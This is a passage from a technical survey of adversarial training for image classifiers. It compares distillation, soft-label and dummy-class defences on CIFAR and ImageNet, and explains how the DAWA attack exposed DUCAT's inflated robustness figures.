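| LBGAT plus TRADES penalty, $\beta = 6$ | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

On CIFAR-100, LBGAT gains 13.5 points of clean accuracy over TRADES at the same robustness, but this TRADES baseline is weak. Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture using plain PGD-AT with early stopping and reached 61.12% clean accuracy and 28.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with that network, LBGAT gains 8.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy, which is still a good tradeoff. When LBGAT includes the TRADES penalty, it gains only 0.9 points of robust accuracy and loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy. These comparisons are approximate because the training recipes differ.

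The clean network also needs its own weights. When Cui and colleagues shared the convolutional layers between the two networks and kept only the batch normalisation layers separate, LBGAT lost 5.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.0 points of accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

### Robust teachers

A student network can gain robustness from an adversarially trained teacher even if the student never trains on a perturbed image. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, to match a robust ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. The student had 38.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with the teacher's 44.5%. With a more robust WideResNet-34-10 as teacher (56.6%), the student reached only 21.7%, and on CIFAR-100 almost no robustness transferred.

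They therefore added an attack on the student. In their method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), the student receives the perturbed image and has to match the teacher's prediction on the clean one. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, went further with RSLAD, which replaces the label with the teacher's prediction in every term of the loss and in the attack.

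In the table, $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's predictions, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two predictions. The table omits temperatures.

| Method | Loss for the weight update | Loss that the attack raises | Student's input | Teacher's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \beta D(S(x'), S(x))$ | $D(S(x'), S(x))$ | Clean and perturbed | None (no separate teacher) |
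| LBGAT | $\mathrm{MSE}(z_S(x'), z_T(x)) + \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$ | Perturbed | Clean |
| ARD | $(1-\alpha)\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \alpha D(S(x'), T(x))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y)$ | Clean and perturbed | Clean |
| RSLAD | $(1-\alpha) D(S(x), T(x)) + \alpha D(S(x'), T(x))$ | $D(S(x'), T(x))$ | Clean and perturbed | Clean |

Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, which removes the clean term from ARD. They also tried giving the teacher the perturbed image, but both clean and robust accuracy fell.

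Their experiments help separate the effect of the target from that of a larger teacher. All robust accuracies are under 20-step PGD:

| Student | Teacher | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | None (PGD-AT) | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | 81.22% | 47.95% |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| MobileNetV2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
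| ResNet-18 | None (PGD-AT) | 76.54% | 44.46% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 79.49% | 51.21% |

A teacher of the same size adds about one point to MobileNetV2, and a larger one adds about 3.5. Most of ARD's gain on this network therefore requires a different teacher, but not a very large or very robust one, since the WideResNet produced hardly more robustness than the ResNet-18. The 6.8-point gain from distilling ResNet-18 into itself is measured against a poor PGD-AT baseline. Zi and colleagues' PGD-AT ResNet-18 had 83.4% clean accuracy and 51.1% under a similar attack. Distilling from a teacher with the same architecture also takes two full training runs, one for the teacher and one for the student, though training the student takes no longer than PGD-AT.

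Zi and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-34-10 as teacher, their ResNet-18 student reached 51.49% on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD, compared with 49.19% with ARD and 49.23% with TRADES. RSLAD trained for 300 epochs and ARD for 200. When they trained ARD for 300 epochs, it reached 49.70%, so longer training explains about half a point of RSLAD's 2.3-point lead. Combining RSLAD's attack with ARD's weight update gave 50.35%, and combining ARD's attack with RSLAD's weight update gave 49.94%. On CIFAR-100, RSLAD beat ARD by 1.1 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

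They then kept the RSLAD loss and changed only the source of the soft labels:

| Source of the soft labels | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinarily trained teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Soft labels therefore aren't enough on their own, and neither is what a teacher learns from clean images. The robust teacher's labels gave 3.6 points more robust accuracy than smoothed labels at the best checkpoint and 7.4 points more at the end of training, because they almost eliminated robust overfitting.

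The failure of the ordinary teacher is hard to reconcile with LBGAT's results. Goldblum and colleagues also found that ordinary teachers made MobileNetV2 less robust than PGD-AT did. LBGAT's clean network adapts to the robust one during training, but BGAT's frozen networks also raised accuracy under PGD, by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. The size of the student may explain the difference. Cui and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10, while the other two groups trained small networks, which may be unable to reproduce a clean network's confident predictions under attack.

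Mixing the original labels with the teacher's gives some control over the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) found that in RSLAD the original labels raise the student's clean accuracy and the teacher's labels raise its robustness, and that near-equal weights give the better compromises. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) uses two teachers and cites B-MTARD, an earlier method in which complementary teachers improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

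### Teachers that are wrong or too confident

A robust teacher is trained on attacks against itself, so an attack on the student can produce images unlike those the teacher was trained on. How much this matters depends on the teacher's input. If the teacher receives the perturbed image and misclassifies it, the student learns the wrong class. If the teacher receives the clean image, the attack can't affect the target, but the student is trained to produce an output at $x'$ that the teacher might not produce there.

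Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, therefore check the teacher on the perturbed image before deciding how much weight to give it. Their method, introspective adversarial distillation or IAD, distinguishes three cases:

- If the teacher classifies the perturbed image well, the student uses the teacher's soft label.
- If the teacher is right on the clean image but not on the perturbed one, the student combines the teacher's soft label with its own.
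- If the teacher is wrong on both, the student uses only its own soft label.

As Zi and colleagues write it, the weight on the teacher is $T_y(x')^\beta$, where $T_y(x')$ is the probability the teacher gives the correct class on the perturbed image. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.9 gives the teacher 90% of the weight and the student's own prediction on the clean image 10%. In their comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with IAD scored 49.10% under AutoAttack, no better than with ARD. Zi and colleagues used a larger teacher than Zhu and colleagues did, so this wasn't quite the intended setting for IAD.

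Later work points to the opposite danger. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD and some of the strongest public models as teachers. Robust accuracies are under AutoAttack, and overfitting is the student's drop under 20-step PGD from its best checkpoint to its last:

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's overfitting |
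|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (Chen) | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi) | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |

The student trained from the most robust teacher was less robust than a model trained with ordinary TRADES. Zi and colleagues had found that student robustness rose and then fell as teachers got larger, and they thought the largest teachers were too complex for the student to learn from. But the Rebuffi teacher is much larger than the Gowal teacher and about as robust, and its student did almost ten points better.

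The two harmful teachers were also very confident on the student's adversarial examples, so their targets were close to the one-hot labels that distillation was supposed to replace. To test whether confidence itself does harm, Lee and Chung gradually mixed the true labels into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs. As the targets became more confident, the student's predictions under attack varied more between training sets, and higher variance went with more overfitting.

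Lee and Chung's remedy, SAAD, gives less weight to images on which the student's attack has no effect on the teacher. IAD does nearly the reverse, relying on the teacher most in those cases. IAD guards against wrong targets, while SAAD guards against overconfident ones, which seem to be the larger problem with today's strongest teachers. Lee and Chung report that SAAD improves accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

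A follow-up, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), traces the harm to particular images. Lee and Chung trained each student architecture 60 times, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and looked for training images that every run misclassified at its most robust checkpoint. There were 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Since the larger networks could learn many of these images, bad labels can't be the main reason the small ones failed.

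Lee and Chung's theory assumes two classes and a student that cannot represent the feature these images depend on. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's score for the correct class is $\sigma(s) - \sigma(t)$, where $s$ and $t$ are the scores of student and teacher and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Before the student has learned anything about such an image, $s = 0$. If the teacher gives both classes equal probability, $t = 0$ too, and the derivative is zero. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 ($t = 4$), the derivative is $0.50 - 0.98 = -0.48$, close to the $-0.50$ that a one-hot label would give. The student can then lower its loss only by memorising noise in the image, and Lee and Chung prove that this noise eventually outweighs the robust feature the student had learned.

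An experiment with a teacher and student of the same size supports the general idea, although the assumption that a student can't detect a feature at all is extreme. The student overfitted less than with PGD-AT when the teacher was an early, well-generalised checkpoint of the same network, and more when it was a late, overfitted checkpoint. Lee and Chung recommend choosing a teacher whose predictions are uncertain on the images the student can't learn. DPLS is meant to produce much the same targets without a teacher by smoothing labels more for hard images.

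*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) changes the teacher's input instead. Its method, CGARD, generates an adversarial example for the student and a separate collaborative example that favours the teacher. CGARD had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the student methods compared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two student architectures.

Distillation is also spreading to certified training, which aims for a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a CIFAR-10 student trained for a perturbation budget of 2/255 had 79.2% clean accuracy and 68.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 88.7% and 72.4% for its ordinary robust teacher. At 8/255, the student lost almost twenty percentage points of clean accuracy.

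### Targets that the network makes for itself

Label smoothing, which ARoW applies to its clean term, takes the least computation of any soft target. With a tenth of the probability spread evenly over ten classes, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The target for a frog image therefore gives "truck" the same probability as "bird". Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that mild smoothing can improve robustness, while heavy smoothing makes classes harder to tell apart and can cause gradient masking.

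Their own method, annealing self-distillation rectification or ADR, makes a different soft label for each image. The teacher is a moving average of the network's own weights, which after each update keeps 99.5% of its old value and takes 0.5% from the current weights. For each image:

1. Run the clean image through the averaged network and soften its output with temperature $\tau$, which gives a distribution $q$.
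2. Find the gap between the class that $q$ ranks first and the correct class, and subtract it from a mixing weight $\lambda$, stopping at zero.
3. Use this reduced weight $\lambda_i$ to mix $q$ with the one-hot label: $\lambda_i q + (1-\lambda_i)\,y$.
4. Use the mixture in place of the label, both in the attack and in the weight update.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the correct class is 1. If the averaged network gives $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the gap is zero and the target is $(0.76, 0.16, 0.08)$. If it wrongly gives $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$, the gap of 0.5 reduces the weight to 0.3, and the target becomes $(0.76, 0.21, 0.03)$. The correct class always has the highest probability in the target, which avoids the problem that TRADES has when its clean prediction is wrong. During training on CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 2, because the averaged network becomes more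 reliable. An infinite temperature would make $q$ uniform and turn ADR into label smoothing.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.81% at the best checkpoint to 43.19% at the last. With ADR it fell from 50.38% to 47.18%, so ADR reduced robust overfitting from 5.6 points to 3.2. ADR hardly changed clean accuracy at the best checkpoint. With TRADES, which overfits less, ADR reduced the drop from 1.9 points to 0.6.

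ADR has no larger teacher and no additional epochs, but it does compute an average of the weights, which can improve robustness by itself. Wu and colleagues tested ADR with and without weight averaging (WA) and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack before and after adding ADR:

| Starting recipe | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 |
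|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 48.81% → 50.38% | 52.12% → 53.25% | 24.95% → 26.87% | 28.45% → 29.35% |
| With WA | 49.93% → 50.85% | 53.97% → 54.10% | 26.27% → 27.51% | 30.22% → 30.46% |
| With WA and AWP | 50.72% → 51.18% | 55.01% → 55.26% | 27.36% → 28.50% | 30.73% → 31.60% |

On the small network, the soft target still adds about a point when both sides use averaged weights. On the large network, it adds only 0.1 to 0.2 points, although Wu and colleagues didn't tune $\lambda$ and $\tau$ for that network. In the last row, ADR also lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points in three of the four cases.

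### Targets that are not labels

A network can also learn from a second task. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) added a loss for predicting how far an image had been rotated. This target requires no manual labeling or teacher network, because the training program sets the rotation. The paper reported consistent gains in robustness to adversarial examples, wrong labels and common image corruptions. It appeared before AutoAttack, so its adversarial results are best read as early evidence that an auxiliary task can help.

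Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use a much richer target. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and many recent robust classifiers train on its output. Huang and colleagues also use its internal activations, in a method called diffusion representation alignment or DRA:

1. Add a little noise to the clean training image and feed it, with its class label, to a frozen diffusion model. Take the activations from the middle of the model and average them over the image.
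2. Attack the classifier as usual and take its internal representation of the perturbed image.
3. Pass that representation through a small three-layer network, which translates it into the diffusion model's space.
4. Subtract 1.2 times the cosine similarity between the two from the adversarial training loss, and update the classifier and the small network.

The classifier receives the perturbed image, while the diffusion model receives a slightly noisy version of the clean image. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR and 13% longer on ImageNet. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model or the small network.

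The results below give clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-B is a recent convolutional network. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights.

| Data set and network | Generated images | Without DRA | With DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% / 55.27% | 89.18% / 57.71% |
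| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% / 63.35% | 92.32% / 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% / 35.72% | 69.85% / 36.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.53% / 36.52% | 69.95% / 37.43% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% / 49.40% | 74.53% / 51.77% |
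| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% / 54.34% | 76.30% / 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% / 54.88% | 76.86% / 55.53% |

Both accuracies rise in every row. On CIFAR-10, the gain is much smaller when training also uses generated images, which suggests that the images and the representations provide some of the same information.

Training the baseline for longer can match most of DRA's gain in robustness but not its gain in clean accuracy. With one million generated images, the baseline reached 91.43% clean accuracy and 63.96% under AutoAttack when it trained for 800 epochs instead of 400. DRA at 400 epochs is 0.1 points higher under AutoAttack and 0.9 points higher in clean accuracy.

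Huang and colleagues also tested other teachers. They trained the same encoder on the same noisy images to classify instead of to remove noise, and used its activations as the target. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 62.62%, below the baseline without alignment, so the benefit depends on what the teacher learned to do. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, gave 63.60%, less than the 64.09% from the diffusion model trained for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they tried the pretrained networks DINOv3, MAE and CLIP as targets, and training collapsed each time, even with a much smaller weight on the alignment term. They attribute this to a conflict with adversarial training, but we can learn little from a collapsed run about how useful the features would be if training were stable.

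Huang and colleagues contrast DRA with ADR and IKL, the improved KL loss. They say both methods gain robustness but lose clean accuracy when training uses generated images. In their own comparison with 20 million generated images, IKL lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 92.44% to 92.16%, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.31% to 67.75%.

They give no result for ADR with generated images, and Wu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 are mixed. Adding a million generated images to ADR lowered clean accuracy from 62.2% to 59.6% on a WideResNet-34-10 but raised it from 57.4% to 57.9% on a ResNet-18. ADR can also lower clean accuracy without generated images. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' network with weight averaging and weight perturbation reached 87.42% without ADR and 86.11% with it. ADR appears to raise clean accuracy in Huang and colleagues' comparison because they set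 the same 86.11% against 84.62%.

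## Extra output classes for adversarial examples

Some methods give perturbed images their own output classes, so the network no longer has to put a clean image and its perturbed version in the same class. Soft labels and teacher networks keep that requirement and change how the target spreads probability over the classes. Wang and colleagues reported very large gains in 2024 using dummy classes, but the method's measured robustness on CIFAR-10 fell by half under an attack that accounted for the extra classes.

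### The case for separate classes

Wang and colleagues trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one each with PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and Cons-AT, and attacked them with 10-step PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. Up to 40% of the adversarial examples fooled all four, and examples that fooled one network usually fooled the others. They conclude that the problem is the methods' shared objective, which requires a network to assign clean and adversarial examples to the same class even though the two may follow different distributions.

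The overlap shows that some images are hard whichever of these losses is used, but the labels may not be the cause. The four networks have the same architecture and training images, so they would share many weaknesses anyway. Each also misclassifies between 17% and 22% of the clean test images, so part of the 40% is probably images that these networks get wrong without any attack. With the same labels, the larger WideResNet-28-10 trained with PGD-AT was about four points more robust.

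Wang and colleagues name only one earlier use of dummy classes, DuRM, which adds one or two classes that no image is supposed to be assigned to. But Levi and Kontorovich (2023) had already doubled the number of classes for adversarial training in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*. Their method, double boundary adversarial training (DBAT), splits each class into two, one for clean examples and one for adversarial examples. They reported 95.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what ordinary training achieves, and said they weren't trying to match the most robust networks.

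They also give a theoretical argument for splitting. Suppose a separate yes-or-no classifier handles each of $k$ classes, and let $V$ be the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a boundary such a classifier can draw. With $n$ training examples and probability $1-\delta$, the gap between training error and error on new inputs is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{V + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

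If each class is the union of two simpler regions with half the VC dimension, splitting the classes replaces $V$ with $V/2$ and $k$ with $2k$. For $V = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound shrinks by 29%, because doubling the classes adds only $\log 2$ while halving the complexity removes 500. The argument's weakness is its assumption that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. An attacker chooses inputs after seeing the trained network, so those inputs may not resemble the perturbed images in training.

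### Two-hot labels and the loss

Wang and colleagues' method, DUCAT (dummy classes-based adversarial training), adds $C$ outputs to a network for $C$ classes and pairs each class $y$ with a dummy class $y + C$. If the highest of the $2C$ outputs is a dummy class, the system subtracts $C$ from its index and returns the real class. For example, if an attack pushes an image of a frog into the "perturbed frog" class, the system still classifies it as a frog.

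The target for each image is "two-hot", with all its probability on the two classes of the pair. For a clean image, the real class gets $\beta_1$ and the dummy class $1-\beta_1$. For the adversarial example, the dummy class gets $\beta_2$ and the real class $1-\beta_2$. With $p$ for the network's probabilities, the loss is

$$-\alpha\big[\beta_1\log p_y(x) + (1-\beta_1)\log p_{y+C}(x)\big] - (1-\alpha)\big[\beta_2\log p_{y+C}(x') + (1-\beta_2)\log p_y(x')\big]$$

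Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. At these settings only the clean image has a soft target, because the perturbed image's target is entirely on the dummy class.

In a three-class problem with an image of class 1, the clean target is $(0.75, 0, 0)$ for the real classes and $(0.25, 0, 0)$ for the dummy classes. If the network assigns the clean image a probability of 0.6 for real class 1 and 0.2 for its dummy class, the clean term is $-0.75\ln 0.6 - 0.25\ln 0.2 = 0.79$. If it assigns the perturbed image a probability of 0.5 for the same dummy class, the perturbed term is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. The loss is the average of the two terms, 0.74.

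The soft clean target mattered a lot. When Wang and colleagues used hard labels for both images ($\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$), the network scored very well on clean images and under 10-step PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. With hard labels, the network must partly learn to recognise that an image has been perturbed, and it can do this by learning the marks of one particular attack. Wang and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the training attack.

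The default version showed a milder form of the same problem. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues train normally for 105 epochs, then use the dummy classes for the last 25. When they started using them five epochs earlier, the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack grew to as much as 20 points. Starting at epoch 120 gave unsatisfactory clean and robust accuracy. The extra outputs add little computation, about 13% per epoch on average.

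### The reported gains

Wang and colleagues added DUCAT to four methods. These are their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Base method | Clean accuracy, without → with DUCAT | AutoAttack, without → with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92% → 88.81% | 46.74% → 58.61% |
| TRADES | 79.67% → 77.74% | 47.62% → 48.17% |
| MART | 77.93% → 80.65% | 46.70% → 50.18% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% → 89.51% | 47.72% → 57.18% |

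With PGD-AT, clean accuracy rose by 5.9 points and robust accuracy by 11.9. Wang and colleagues estimate that the field improves by one point a year. At that rate, the robust gain from widening the last layer and changing the label would amount to more than a decade of progress. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 14.2 points, from 56.56% to 70.71%, but AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

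TRADES gained half a point of robust accuracy and lost nearly two points of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its training attack, which doesn't use the label. The resulting examples help to place the boundary but may not form a coherent group that a dummy class could represent.

Two of the paper's additional tests contain warning signs. At a budget of 32/255, four times the training budget, the PGD-AT network had 0.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the DUCAT version had 6.74%. Wang and colleagues read this as better generalisation to unseen budgets, but one would also expect it if the attack used its larger budget to push images further into the dummy class.

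The other test checked whether an attacker could get around the pairing by targeting a specific class. Under 10-step PGD aimed at a random real class, the DUCAT network scored 70.23%. Wang and colleagues point out that this is higher than its 65.10% under the untargeted attack, so the targeted attack is less dangerous. But plain PGD-AT scored 73.02% under the same targeted attack. DUCAT led PGD-AT by 13 points under the untargeted attack but trailed it by almost three under the targeted one, despite having higher clean accuracy. A single random target is a weak attack, so this test could give only a partial indication of how large the problem was.

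### A success that changes nothing

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain what went wrong in the evaluation. AutoAttack treats an image as defeated, and stops working on it, once some output exceeds that of the true class. With logits $z$, its condition is

$$z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i < 0$$

For an ordinary classifier this is the right condition. For DUCAT, the attack has to beat both classes of the pair:

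$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+C}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+C\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose the true class has a logit of 2, its paired dummy class 5, and the highest-scoring other class 4. The first expression is $2 - 5 = -3$, so AutoAttack records a success and stops attacking the image. The second is $5 - 4 = 1$, so the system still returns the right answer. Wang and colleagues then count the image as robust, although the attack was never used to reduce the remaining gap of 1.

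Running an ordinary attack for longer wouldn't fix this, because cross-entropy PGD pushes towards each wrong class in proportion to its probability. If we ignore any other outputs, the three logits above give probabilities of 0.04, 0.71 and 0.26. The attack therefore pushes almost three times as hard towards the dummy class, where the defence is designed to send the image, as towards the real rival.

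Wang and colleagues let the attacker know the architecture, weights and gradients, but they exclude the conversion from dummy to real classes. They argue that it isn't part of the network's computation, and that a developer could shuffle the pairing so that an attacker would have to infer it from many queries. This protection is weak because DUCAT trains the network to put a quarter of the probability on the paired class for every clean image. An attacker with the weights could probably find the pairs by running a few ordinary photographs of each class.

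### Attacking both classes of the pair

The attack of Yu and colleagues raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one for each class of the pair:

$$a\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y+C), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+C})}}$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the logit vector divided by the gap between its two largest entries, which reduces rounding errors in the gradient, and the attack treats both this gap and $a$ as constants when it differentiates. One run works as follows:

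1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Check the second condition above. Stop only if a class outside the pair has the highest logit.
3. Compute $a$, which puts more weight on whichever class of the pair currently has the higher logit.
4. Take a gradient step that raises the weighted loss, with momentum and a step size that shrinks over the run, and project back into the budget.

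In the example, $c = 2$ gives $a = 0.002$, so almost all of the weight is on the dummy class. The gradient now pushes the dummy logit down by 0.29 per unit step and the real rival's logit up by 0.26. As the true and dummy logits approach each other, $a$ moves towards one half and the attack works on both. Yu and colleagues found that a $c$ of about 2 was most effective against PGD-AT with DUCAT. A very large $c$, which makes the weight switch abruptly between the two classes, weakened the attack.

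They tested three of the four DUCAT combinations, leaving out TRADES. The longer run uses 1,000 steps and also aims at specific wrong classes. The last column gives Wang and colleagues' result for the same base method without dummy classes:

| Network | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps | Base method, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT + DUCAT | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% | 46.74% |
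| CIFAR-10, MART + DUCAT | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% | 46.70% |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT + DUCAT | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% | 47.72% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT + DUCAT | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% | 25.02% |
| CIFAR-100, MART + DUCAT | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% | 25.00% |
| CIFAR-100, Cons-AT + DUCAT | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% | 25.39% |

Under the new attack, every DUCAT network tested scores below its own baseline, by 17.2 points for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is the appropriate test for the baselines because they have no dummy classes to divert an attack. On CIFAR-10, the combinations that had seemed to gain most from DUCAT also lost most under the new attack. If that pattern holds, TRADES with DUCAT would lose the least, but nobody has reported testing it.

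The drop comes from the change of objective, not from a stronger search. Yu and colleagues also ran the MIFPE attack, which divides the logits in the same way but lowers only the true class. With the same number of steps, step sizes and momentum, it left PGD-AT with DUCAT at 65.14%, about twice the 32.01% under DAWA. DAWA lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in its full run of 4,900.

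A chart in the same paper gives different numbers for PGD-AT with DUCAT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255: 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under the 100-step attack and 26.42% under the 1,000-step attack. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from a separately trained network. The 58.61% and 29.52% are from their main results, where the clean and AutoAttack figures match Wang and colleagues' averages for the ResNet-18. The defence scores well below plain PGD-AT in both sets of results.

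### One class for everything suspicious

Other defences add a single "none of the above" class and reject inputs assigned to it. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) explains that real images fill only a small part of the input space, yet an ordinary classifier divides the whole space among its real classes. Boundaries can then pass close to an image in directions that have no visual meaning. With a null class, the network can assign the rest of the space to that class and shrink the regions of the real classes.

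This creates the same gap in an evaluation. If the logit of 5 in the earlier example belongs to the null class, an ordinary attack again stops too soon, because the system would reject the image instead of giving the wrong answer. A successful attack has to raise a wrong real class above both the true class and the null class. In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026) examined how seven attacks on image classifiers and one on text classifiers fail against such defences, and adapted all eight. Using the adapted attacks, they found that an extra class alone doesn't solve the problem of evasion.

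Rejection is also a weaker outcome than DUCAT's conversion. A driver-assistance system that refuses to classify a perturbed stop sign avoids mistaking it for a speed limit sign but still fails to recognise it. Whether a rejection counts as robust depends on what the attacker wants, so accuracy figures for the two kinds of defence aren't directly comparable.

### What remains of the idea

DUCAT's gain in clean accuracy is real, since measuring it involves no attack. But DUCAT loses more robustness than other methods do for similar clean accuracy. Compared with TRADES at a weight of 0.4 in the original sweep, PGD-AT with DUCAT has 0.9 points more clean accuracy and 12 points less robust accuracy. The TRADES robust accuracy was measured with 20-step PGD. AutoAttack would lower it, but probably not by 12 points. MART with DUCAT has lower clean and robust accuracy than plain PGD-AT.

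More fundamentally, the extra classes don't relax the requirement on the system as a whole. Choosing the highest of $2C$ outputs and converting it to a real class is the same as giving each real class the score $\max(z_y, z_{y+C})$ and choosing the highest of $C$ scores. The system is therefore an ordinary classifier with an unusual last layer, and it still has to return the same answer for a clean image and all its permitted perturbations. The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved for conflicting features applies to it, as to every classifier. An evaluator could also run AutoAttack on the $C$ combined scores, which would at least give the attack the right condition for success.

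A better version would also use the right condition during training, so that the network learns from perturbations that escape the pair. DBAT partly does this. Levi and Kontorovich noticed that an untargeted attack could move an image into its own adversarial class, so their training attack targets a random class outside the pair. Yu and colleagues tested only DUCAT networks, so their results don't show how DBAT would fare. Wang and colleagues could make a similar change to DUCAT, but they chose its label weights and starting epoch using tests that rewarded falling into the dummy class, so those settings would need retuning.

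## Extra images: unlabelled, out-of-distribution and generated

Extra training images have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far more than new perturbations, targets or output classes. In Schmidt and colleagues' theory, robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification, which gave researchers a reason to look for more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they had to find or generate others, choose a label for each, and decide what share of each batch should be new images.

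### Photographs labelled by an ordinary network

An ordinary classifier is already accurate on clean images, so its predictions can stand in for human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, built robust self-training on this idea. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Collect the images. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web search results. Carmon and colleagues trained a network to tell the ten classes from everything else, removed near-copies of the test images, and kept the 50,000 images per class about which this network was most confident.
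2. Train an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone. It reached 96.0% clean accuracy. Use it to give each of the 500,000 extra images a pseudo-label, which is simply the class it predicts.
3. Train a new network with TRADES at $\beta = 6$. Each batch has 128 original images and 128 extra ones, and the loss treats the pseudo-labels as correct.

Because the two halves of the batch are equal, training uses each original image about ten times as often as each extra one.

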